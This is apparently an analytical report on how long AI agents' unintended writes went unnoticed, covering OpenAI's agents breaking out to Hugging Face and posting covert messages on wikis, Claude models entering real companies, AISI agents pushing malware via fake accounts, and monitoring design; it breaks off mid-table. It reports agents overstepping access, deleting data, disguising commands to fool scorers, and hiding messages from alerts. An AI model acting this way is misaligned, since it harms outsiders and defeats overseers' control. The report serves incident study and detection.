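OpenAI made the connection to the attack on Hugging Face's servers when the two companies compared what they had found. The internal alert had at first led only to the store, and Hugging Face's announcement had prompted only a customer's question. Two early public accounts made the discovery sound simpler, and neither fits the dated events well. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack and then said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the break-in on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported instead that staff did not realise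 their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's announcement.

### Could OpenAI have acted sooner?

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published the same day, OpenAI says the signals "should have" done so, and also blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

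Forty-six days before the first upload that began the break-in, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were using the internet when they were not allowed to and communicating when they were supposed to work alone. Hindsight makes it easier to see where the messages would lead, but a team did not need it to recognize either violation.

An earlier response might still have failed. On 5 July, OpenAI closed the route the agents had used to gain control of the store, but the agents found another way out within days. If responders had stopped the test on 27 June, made the same repairs and restarted it, much the same could have happened a week earlier.

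Acting in May would have had a better chance of changing the outcome. According to Willison's timeline, on 11 June, 16 days after the staff observation, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model that later drove the break-in. The message board and the unauthorised internet access were both available while that model trained. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded improvised communication between agents, which made it more likely to recur. Closing the board in May would have removed one place where the model could learn to communicate this way, but agents also found other ways to leave messages for one another.

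OpenAI may also have had an earlier, general warning about its monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident to say that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The employees said that executives wanted the tests to proceed as fast as possible and added no new safeguards. This warning could not have revealed a particular write, but it may help explain why so few signals came from the tests themselves. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that the programs it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

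### How much of this account has anyone checked?

Nearly everything known about how OpenAI detected these changes comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood inquiry does not provide an independent account. OpenAI set the inquiry's period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry left out the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's network and OpenAI's own investigation. These limits exclude the May observation and the alert of 19 July. The decision of 27 June falls within the period, but OpenAI's handling of it was outside the inquiry's scope. Wijk and colleagues also did not see the technical report before it was published and did not try to confirm it.

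The work of Wijk and colleagues supports the account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but it also raises a question about using transcripts as evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command it ran, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, so anyone who relies on transcripts for attribution would want to know which copy they are reading.

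The technical report also leaves out writes to other websites. On 4 September, outside researchers called the Nightingale collective published evidence that agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as another message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Willison dates the first post to 24 May, two days before the earliest outside write in OpenAI's list.

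OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), but its statement did not say when it had learned of the posts. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the wiki, and inferred that staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice the posts and when it learned that its agents might have used other sites, and set a deadline of 24 September for an answer (Blumenthal, 2026). On the day of the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had already identified several more sites.

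## How long did unintended changes last in other agent incidents?

OpenAI dated its agents' changes to the minute. For most other incidents, the public record gives only a month, the day of a press statement, or no date. The table compares fifteen cases from July 2025 to October 2026. A range of days means that only the months are known. If an affected outsider noticed before the people running the agent did, the table lists both times.

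| Case | Unintended write | Written | Discovered | Latency | First signal and who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted a live database | July 2025 | July 2025 | Unknown, probably short | Missing data; the user |
| Kiro at AWS | Deleted a working environment (Amazon disputes the blame) | December 2025 | December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS | Deleted a live database and its backups | April 2026 | April 2026 | Unknown, probably short | Missing data; the company |
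| Meta's internal forum | Posted a reply without permission | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Changed settings on an outsider's machine | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182–242 days | Transcript review; Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deleted an account at a real company | Probably April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85–114 days | Transcript review; Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research model | Left a remote-control script on an outsider's system | Probably June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 24–53 days | Transcript review; Anthropic |
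| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Unknown | 24 July 2026 | About 1 hour at the registry, unknown at Anthropic | Automatic security check; the registry |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Broke into a real website; changes unknown | Unknown | By 29 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Altered a company's internal systems | Unknown | By 5 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
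| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems; no lasting change reported | May 2026 | By July 2026 | At most 91 days | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Proposed malicious code and created fake accounts | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Up to 3 days | Alert on outgoing data; security team |
| DseWiki | Posted messages on a German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 9 days at the wiki, unknown at OpenAI | Odd posts; a moderator |
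| RubyGems | Uploaded hundreds of software packages | May 2026 | May 2026 | Unknown | Flood of packages; the registry's defenders |
| Wikimedia | Edited pages meant for practice | From 12 May 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | At most 148 days | Deliberate search; Wikimedia |

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was attempting an exercise built by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for security risks. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open, and the model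 ended up in real companies' systems.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and described what each model had changed. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional one because their names were nearly identical. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model counted 433 users in the company's database, downloaded their data and deleted one account. Only that account's owner had an obvious reason to complain, and people who can't log in tend to suspect their password first. The run ended when the company's server stopped responding. Anthropic doesn't say whether ordinary users also lost service, which would have been much easier to notice.

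The model also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the database (CTF stands for capture the flag, the type of exercise it was attempting). Anthropic suspects that other uninvited AI agents had left them. Any employee who scrolled through the company's user list could have seen the accounts.

Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had detected anything. Later in its post, Anthropic says more broadly that the affected organisations had not noticed, although it had so far heard from only two.

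The July post doesn't date each incident, but it does say that the earliest go back to April. Those were probably the Opus 4.7 runs, since Opus 4.7 is the oldest of the three models. If so, they went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic's unnamed research model probably left its remote-control script in June 2026, because its reasoning refers to that month as the current date. The script would then have been in place for 24 to 53 days when Anthropic found the transcript. Anthropic doesn't say when anyone removed it.

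The fourth and oldest incident happened in January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up on the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered a stranger's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. Anthropic's July search missed this transcript, and the company came across it in August while gathering material for METR. By then the change was six to eight months old.

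These intervals depend mostly on when Anthropic looked. The runs had 10 to 34 hours of active work, and once a run ended, the agent did nothing that could attract attention. If OpenAI had published its disclosure a month later, the changes would probably have gone unnoticed for about a month longer.

Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour. By then, 15 machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter its owner's live database.

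PyPI recognised the bad package quickly, but Anthropic didn't know about it until 24 July. PyPI removed it as another malicious upload from an account with a throwaway email address, and had no evident reason to connect it with an AI company's test. Counting only the hour PyPI took would make this one of the fastest discoveries in the table, but it would leave out the entry into the database, which happened elsewhere and which removing the package did not undo.

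### One exercise provider, several AI companies

The same provider's exercises also led to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had notified it on 29 July about a model that had exploited a real website and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI doesn't say when this happened. The notice came five days after Anthropic found its own cases and two days after Anthropic told Irregular, so OpenAI probably learned of the incident because of Anthropic's discovery.

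Even less is public about the Meta incident. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Muse Spark 1.1 model changed a company's internal systems. Meta's statement, which appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), confirms that a model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service but does not mention any changes. The claim that the model made unintended changes rests on unnamed sources, and it is not known when the changes were made or discovered.

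Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, and Google knew about it in July, according to a news report that Willison quotes. The intrusions therefore went unnoticed for one to three months, or less if Google learned of them before July. Google says that its model withdrew each time it identified the company as real, and it may have left no lasting changes.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody noticed this sooner. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. The logs were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out, so a tool that flagged attacks would have flagged nearly everything. A person reading the logs would have had to notice that the address under attack was real. The faulty deletions at Google Music were probably also hard to spot among the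 intended ones.

Irregular doesn't date any of these writes or say how many there were. It also describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, not materially separate incidents, which is reasonable when explaining what went wrong in the test setup. But each company whose systems an agent entered had its own write and its own chance to notice it, so the incidents should be counted separately when comparing how long the writes went unnoticed. They shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because one mistake caused them and one disclosure by OpenAI seems to have brought most of them to light.

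### Three days at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week but discovered it differently. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times between 25 and 28 July with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

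In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, and someone warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent then defended its proposal from two accounts, using one to pose as an independent reviewer.

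AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the code proposal, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the oldest change was about three days old.

The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had nothing in place to monitor the exercise as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If GitHub had let it connect normally, this alert might never have appeared. The people who examined the code could see it was malicious, but nothing suggests they knew a British government institute was behind it.

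Stopping the agents did not remove what they had written. One had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to clean up the messages and accounts before publishing a description of the incident. AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions on 3 August, up to nine days after they happened. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar undetected behaviour.

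### Noticed in days, explained in months

Outsiders sometimes notice an agent's change long before its operator acknowledges it, as happened with DseWiki, a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a human moderator noticed and cleaned up the posts on 2 June, nine days after the first one. The agents kept posting, and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they saved copies under names beginning with ZZZ.

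The moderator had noticed a problem but seems to have treated it as spam, which it resembled. Outside researchers publicly linked the posts to OpenAI on 4 September, 103 days after the first one. They had started looking for agents on the web only after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, had still not heard from OpenAI.

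RubyGems, the registry for Ruby software, had a similar experience on a larger scale. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that it had paused new sign-ups during a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages, and that nobody knew who was responsible. Four months later, three of the researchers who had investigated the wikis attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. The registry had noticed the packages right away, but only people outside it could have explained where they came from.

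Some of the edits to Wikimedia's sites were much easier to miss. After the news about the German wiki, the foundation that runs Wikipedia searched for traces of the same agents and found edits to its sandbox pages, where newcomers can practise. Willison dates the first to about 12 May and reported the foundation's findings on 7 October, 148 days later. Many volunteers watch Wikipedia for bad edits, but a meaningless edit on a page meant for tests would not ordinarily count as one.

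A small number of changes can also escape notice. Fortune reported in September that from May to July, agents had left links for each other in nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. DseWiki received hundreds of times as many edits, so a visitor was far more likely to see one.

PyPI, RubyGems and DseWiki's moderator saw the changes but lacked the transcripts that would have explained them, whereas Anthropic had the transcripts but had not read them with this question in mind. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in the same position in July, until they compared credentials.

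### Deletions that nobody could miss

When an agent deletes something that people are using, they usually notice without having to check for it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the software company Replit's coding agent, wrote on X that it had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. Lemkin noticed because his data was gone, but he did not publish exactly how long after the deletion that was.

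PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the data and the backups with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. He also blamed Railway for a design that let one request delete both. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long it went unnoticed.

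The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December because Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate an environment it was working on. Amazon confirmed that a tool customers use to track their spending was interrupted in one region, but disputed the agent's role. It attributed the event to an employee's misconfigured access permissions and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same thing.

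The two accounts are compatible, because a person can give an agent permissions it should not have, and the agent can then choose a destructive step. Neither account helps much in estimating how long the interruption went unnoticed, because the 13 hours measure its full length. Amazon may have known within a minute and spent the rest of the time repairing the damage.

At Meta, wrong advice from an internal agent led to employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, Bonifield reported for The Verge. An engineer had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent also posted a public reply on the company forum by itself. The incident falls between the obvious cases and the hard-to-notice ones, because the post was plainly visible but the danger came from what somebody did after reading it.

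The table has no case in which an agent gradually filled a company's own database with wrong but plausible values and someone later published the dates. The closest is Opus 4.7's deletion of one account among 433, which Anthropic found by reading a transcript and which the account's owner may have blamed on a technical fault. The gap in the table is weak evidence that agents rarely corrupt data slowly, because a company like the invented shop at the start of this report would probably correct its 340 wrong addresses, apologise to the customer and tell nobody else.

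### Why the latencies look too short

The table can include only writes that somebody has found, so it underrepresents those that take a long time to find. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect could be.

Suppose agents make unintended writes at a constant rate over $T = 120$ days, and the writes take $\mu = 100$ days on average to discover. Suppose also that the time to discovery follows an *exponential distribution*, meaning a write that is still hidden has the same chance of being discovered each day, however old it is. On day 120, somebody lists all the writes discovered so far.

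A write from the first day has had 120 days to surface, and the probability that it has done so is $1 - e^{-1.2}$, or about 70%. A write from day 110 has had only ten days, which gives it a chance of less than 10%. Averaged over all the days on which a write could have happened, the share found is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\mu}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\mu}\right) = 1 - \frac{100}{120}\left(1 - e^{-1.2}\right) \approx 0.42$$

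So 58% of the writes are absent from the list, and the ones on it were found unusually fast. A latency of 5 days fits into the period if the write happened on any of the first 115 days. A latency of 100 days fits only if the write happened in the first 20. Each latency $\ell$ therefore counts in proportion to $T - \ell$, and the average on the list is

$$m = \frac{\int_0^T \ell\,(T-\ell)\,e^{-\ell/\mu}\,d\ell}{\int_0^T (T-\ell)\,e^{-\ell/\mu}\,d\ell} \approx 33 \text{ days}$$

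The true average is three times as long. The list's median is also too low, at about 27 days when the true median is 69.

Statisticians call this *right truncation*, meaning that a case enters the data only if it ends before the closing date. It is more troublesome than *censoring*, in which the researcher knows that a case exists but not when it will end, as when a doctor loses touch with a patient. Here, nobody has a list of the undiscovered changes, so researchers don't know which cases are missing.

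The distortion grows with the latency that one is trying to measure:

| True average latency | Share found by day 120 | Average latency of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 92% | 9 days |
| 100 days | 42% | 33 days |
| 1,000 days | 6% | 39 days |

In this model, the average delay on the list cannot exceed 40 days, a third of the period, however slow discovery is. An average in the high thirties could mean that writes typically stay hidden for several months or for several years. Counting the cases would not help distinguish these, because many writes with slow discovery can produce the same list as a few with fast discovery.

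Real latencies are unlikely to be exponential, and agents have not made writes at an even rate. Companies are using more agents each year, so a larger share of all writes is recent and has had little time to surface, which makes the bias worse. The comparison table spans about fifteen months, so it could not include a write that takes two years to come to light.

Waiting is one way to reduce the bias. If the same writes from the first 120 days were tracked until day 480, about 98% would have surfaced, with an average latency of 93 days. But this requires a fixed group of writes. Adding new incidents to the list every month keeps bringing in quick discoveries, so the bias never goes away.

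A retrospective search like Anthropic's gets around part of the problem, because it can find old writes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but the latencies it produces depend on when the search happens. If someone searched everything on day 120, when the average write was 60 days old, and nobody had noticed any of the writes before, the average latency would be 60 days. Anthropic's figures of up to 242 days are best read as minimums for how long those changes would have lasted without a search. Averaging them with the registry's one hour would not produce a meaningful number.

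Early counts can be incomplete, as the growing list of websites that OpenAI's agents used shows. The agents did most of this activity between May and July. The first report, on 4 September, focused on one German wiki. Reuters soon counted at least ten more sites, and a researcher told it that "we have no idea how much is out there". By 10 September, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had identified 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to The Express Tribune (2026). That same day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding more.

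### Which incidents become public

Companies don't always disclose incidents when they discover them. Google knew in July that its model had entered three companies' systems, but disclosed this only on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the events did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time. Under that rule, a small, harmless or quickly repaired change would never appear in a public list of incidents.

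OpenAI gave a related reason for its silence about the German wiki. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, the company said it had regarded the episode as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a conventional security incident.

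Truncation shortens the latencies on any list, but it is harder to predict how latencies are affected by which incidents get publicised. Users publicise deleted databases, which have short latencies, because the loss is sudden and easy to describe. AI companies and journalists publicise break-ins by the newest models, which can have latencies of months because the agents wrote to systems that their operators were not watching. Neither group includes cases like an agent changing a date of birth in its employer's own records.

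The cybersecurity cases are also unusual because the companies had switched off some safeguards and instructed the models to attack something, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents change outside systems. They are better evidence of whether organisations notice such changes, since an organisation that misses an intruder's new account is unlikely to notice one that a scheduling assistant created by mistake.

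### What an incident report should record

Databases of AI incidents don't necessarily provide better dates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that draws on news articles and has at least two entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the event in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who calculated latencies from these entries would count the case twice, with the agents going unnoticed for more than two years in one instance and more than three in the other.

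News reports also get the end of the interval wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, although the moderator had been deleting posts since 2 June. The start date depends on which edits or attempts count. tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, while Willison lists test edits on another site's practice page on 11 May.

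These errors could be corrected because a wiki publicly records the time of every edit. Outsiders can't check when an unnamed company's database was changed. Anthropic, Meta and Irregular had good reason not to name the companies, but they could still have published the dates.

Ezell and colleagues propose a fuller standard for reports about agents. A report should identify the exact model and system version, link to their public documentation, and include the activity log with sensitive parts removed. For each tool the agent had, it should give the version, what the tool allowed the agent to do, what it gave access to, and whether using it required a password or key. With this information, an investigator can reconstruct what happened and test explanations for it.

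Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep more than they publish, including complete inputs and outputs with timestamps and session identifiers, a log of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For an unintended write, the state beforehand is especially valuable because it shows what the affected record used to contain, so developers can confirm the damage and repair it.

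The proposal is about why incidents happen. Its timestamps would usually be enough to date the agent's change, but its list of what a report should contain has no entry for when anyone noticed. Published accounts have the same gap. The publication date is nearly always available, and the date a company learned of its own incident often is. Reports commonly omit the exact day of the change, its first observable effect, when the affected outsider noticed, and when somebody removed or reversed the change. AISI's report is better than most because it gives a range of days for the activity, the morning of the alert, and the time needed to stop the runs.

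A useful report would date all six moments from write to containment, separately for the agent's operator and for anyone affected, and would give a range where the exact time is uncertain. It would also include how the change was discovered, because a 90-day latency that ended with a customer's complaint reflects how visible the change was, while one that ended with a search mainly reflects when the search took place. Since a search can miss things, the report should also list the period and systems searched.

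Investigators can't do any of this once the logs are gone. Anthropic could reconstruct the January incident because it still had the transcript in August. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected violations of its rules. If a customer's agent had made the same change in January, under that default Anthropic would have had no transcript of it after 2 March, five months before anyone looked.

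## Do alerts on symptoms or alerts on causes notice an agent's change sooner?

Few of the changes described so far set off an alert at the organisation that ran the agent. Engineers who want to catch more of them can set alerts on symptoms or on causes. A *symptom-based alert* fires when users or dependent systems are getting bad service, for instance when too many web pages fail to load. A *cause-based alert* fires on an internal event that is likely to lead to harm, such as the creation of an administrator account, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Reliability engineers mostly advise against cause-based alerts, even though they should fire sooner because causes come before symptoms.

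### Why reliability engineers prefer symptoms

*My Philosophy on Alerting* is the best-known case for alerting on symptoms. Ewaschuk wrote it after seven years on call, and Google later expanded its ideas into its own guidance. Ewaschuk points out that users don't care whether a database server is down, only whether their queries fail. An alert on failed queries will catch a dead server, network faults, overloaded processors and problems nobody has thought of. Since engineers need that alert in any case, an alert on the server mostly adds a second alarm for the same trouble. It can also be a false alarm, because engineers sometimes take a server out of use on purpose, and another server may take over without users noticing.

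Each unnecessary alarm burdens the person who has to respond to it. Ewaschuk says he can react with urgency only a few times a day before he tires. He considers an alert broken if it is right less than half the time, and would re-examine one that is wrong 10% of the time. *Alerting*, the guide for the widely used monitoring tool Prometheus, still recommends his essay and advises alerting on symptoms and keeping alerts to a minimum.

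Ewaschuk allows exceptions to alerting on symptoms, and two of them matter for agents. Some symptoms appear only when it is too late to act, such as a full disk, so engineers need an earlier warning. Some causes also do too little damage to stand out. If a service normally succeeds 99.99% of the time, an event that breaks 0.001% of requests is hidden by the ordinary failures, and only an alert on the event itself will catch it. An agent that permanently deletes data fits the first exception, and one that alters a few hundred records fits the second.

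Google's monitoring chapter similarly tells engineers to worry only about "very definite, very imminent causes" and never to raise an alert just because something looks a bit odd. But it makes an exception for security auditing of narrow parts of a system, and says it doesn't cover the analysis of security breaches. An agent that creates accounts or edits records unrelated to its task is more like an intruder than an overloaded server, so the chapter's general advice may not apply to it.

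### How fast an error-budget alert fires

Engineers usually base symptom alerts on a service level objective. Suppose the objective is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The *error budget* is the 0.1% that may fail, and the *burn rate* is how fast the service uses up that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging someone when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget within an hour. In a 30-day month, 2% of the budget should last 14.4 hours, so the service is using it 14.4 times too fast. If the budget allows a 0.1% error rate, the alert fires when the error rate averaged over the past hour exceeds 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%.

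How long that takes depends on how bad the fault is. Let $S$ be the objective, $W$ the length of the averaging window and $B$ the burn rate that triggers the alert. Suppose traffic is steady, nothing failed before the fault, and from then on a share $e$ of requests fails. After a time $t$, the average error rate over the window is $e\,t/W$. The alert fires when this average reaches $B(1-S)$, which gives

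$$t = \frac{1-S}{e} \times W \times B$$

For a total failure, $e = 1$, and the one-hour alert fires after $0.001 \times 3{,}600 \times 14.4 \approx 52$ seconds. The formula holds only for $t \le W$. After that, the window covers only time during the fault, so the average stops rising and an alert that has not already fired will not fire.

Google combines this alert with two slower ones. One fires at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, and the other at a burn rate of 1 over three days.

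| Share of requests failing | One hour, burn rate 14.4 | Six hours, burn rate 6 | Three days, burn rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 s | 2 min 10 s | 4 min 19 s |
| 5% | 17 min | 43 min | 1 h 26 min |
| 1% | Never | 3 h 36 min | 7 h 12 min |
| 0.5% | Never | Never | 14 h 24 min |
| 0.05% | Never | Never | Never |

A fault that breaks 0.5% of requests would use up the month's error budget in six days, but only the three-day alert catches it, after 14.4 hours. Google recommends sending that alert as a ticket for the next working day, not as a page. It also recommends pairing each alert's window with a second window a twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does. For a steady fault, the second window doesn't change when the alert fires.

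The method works poorly for services with few requests. In Google's example of a service that gets ten requests an hour, a single failure produces a burn rate of 1,000 for that hour and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, so the alert fires on every error. A company whose agents do ten tasks an hour would have the same problem if it counted each bad task as a failure. Google accepts that every failure may be worth investigating when each one is serious, but notes that the alert arrives too late to prevent it.

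A more serious problem for unintended writes is that $e$ includes only the failures the system detects. When the agent in the invented shop overwrote the addresses, the database reported success, so $e$ stayed at zero and none of the three alerts would ever fire.

The problem here is what companies measure, more than the principle of alerting on symptoms. Ewaschuk includes correct and complete data among the few things users care about. One of Google's examples of a symptom is private content that anyone can read, which causes no errors. The shop could likewise count every returned parcel as a failed request, although returns arrive days after the write and some parcels come back for ordinary reasons. Such measurements are rare in practice. Srinivas and colleagues found that Microsoft's monitors most often measured success rate, while fewer than 5% of services monitored the quality of successful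 results.

### When a system looks healthy from the inside

In 2017, Huang, Guo and colleagues used the term *gray failure* for faults that affect a system's users but that the system's own checks miss. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (muratbuffalo, 2019) gives examples such as a component that loses data packets at random, runs slowly or is short of memory. The component still responds when a monitoring program checks whether it is running. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that appears to work perfectly when probed from inside the data centre, while its users have spent the past hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall.

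Huang and colleagues attribute most major cloud breakdowns to subtle faults like these, because cloud systems can replace a component that stops outright but not one that nobody knows is failing. Ewaschuk recommends measuring a service as close to the user as possible, for example where requests enter the system. That would reveal the blocked firewall in some set-ups. For the shop's addresses, it would mean checking whether orders reach the customer's door.

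Writes that harm only outsiders involve a third point of view:

| Unintended write | Operator's monitors | Operator's users | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a live database | Failure | Failure | No effect |
| Overwrites delivery addresses | Healthy | Failure, days later | A stranger may get a parcel |
| Posts messages on somebody else's wiki | Healthy | Healthy | Failure |

Measuring service quality from the customer's side, the usual answer to gray failure, would not have helped, because OpenAI's customers had no reason to notice the messages on DseWiki. The wiki's moderator saw the symptom, but none of OpenAI's monitors covered what he saw.

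An operator could learn some of what outsiders notice by making its agents identify themselves and publishing an address for complaints, but only if strangers take the trouble to write. It could also monitor what its agents do, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

### What a cause-based alert on an agent would look for

Four kinds of event seem worth an alert, judging by the incidents so far.

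| Event | Case it might have caught | Likely false alarms | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual use of an account | OpenAI's agents using accounts linked to its package store in July | A new task that needs different access | Misuse that resembles the account's normal work |
| New account or new permissions | Two administrator accounts in OpenAI's store on 26 June | Staff setting up a service | Changes made through an existing account |
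| Bulk deletion | Google Music's deletion program | Routine clean-ups | The one account that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted |
| Write outside the task's scope | Files that agents left in OpenAI's store from April | Tasks whose instructions leave something out | Wrong values in records the agent is allowed to edit |

An alert on writes outside the task's scope most closely matches the definition of an unintended write because it compares what the agent wrote with what the user authorised. It needs a list of authorised writes that a program can check. For OpenAI's store, this list would have been easy to draw up because the agents were only supposed to download packages. An alert on any upload could have fired on 20 April, 36 days before a team happened to see an agent posting messages. With a rule this simple, though, the store could just as well refuse uploads as alert on them.

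Where the limits of a task are less clear, refusing is riskier and an alert makes more sense, but the alert is harder to write. The shop's agent needed permission to edit the customer table, so a rule that allowed any change to the table would have let the wrong addresses through. A rule that allowed changes only to the postcode column would have caught the first wrong address, but someone would have had to write it for a one-off task. An alert on the number of changed records would not have been much use, since the task was to change a large number of them.

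Alerts on unusual account use also depend on preparation. If a hundred agents with different tasks share an account, as many of OpenAI's did, almost any activity can look normal for that account, and an alert that does fire won't show which agent to stop.

The main weakness of cause-based alerts is that somebody has to anticipate the cause. On their first message board, OpenAI's agents left notes as text inside files. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, the agents created folders and put the messages in the folders' names. An alert that searched uploaded files for messages would have stopped firing just as the second, much larger board began. A symptom-based alert would not have depended on where the messages were, but it would have fired only if the traffic had slowed the store down or stopped it again.

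Broad rules leave fewer gaps but flag much harmless activity. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like those it had found in July, the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A retrospective search can be this broad because a model reads the results and no one has to respond immediately. An alert would have to be narrower, but one limited to exercises in which the agent should have no internet access might have caught the incidents as they happened.

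Using models to sort alarms may make broad rules more practical than they were when Ewaschuk wrote. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. A combination of several signals revealed the July break-in, so no single rule had to be reliable enough to page someone.

### Which type fired first?

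*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud servers. Early one morning, the cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with training records and found that the violations coincided with runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either. Mining takes computing power away from training, so it could in principle have shown up as a symptom, but the team notes that its first signal did not come from the training curves, the graphs of how well the model is learning.

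The table lists the first known signal to reach the organisation in each case.

| Organisation and case | First signal | Type |
|---|---|---|
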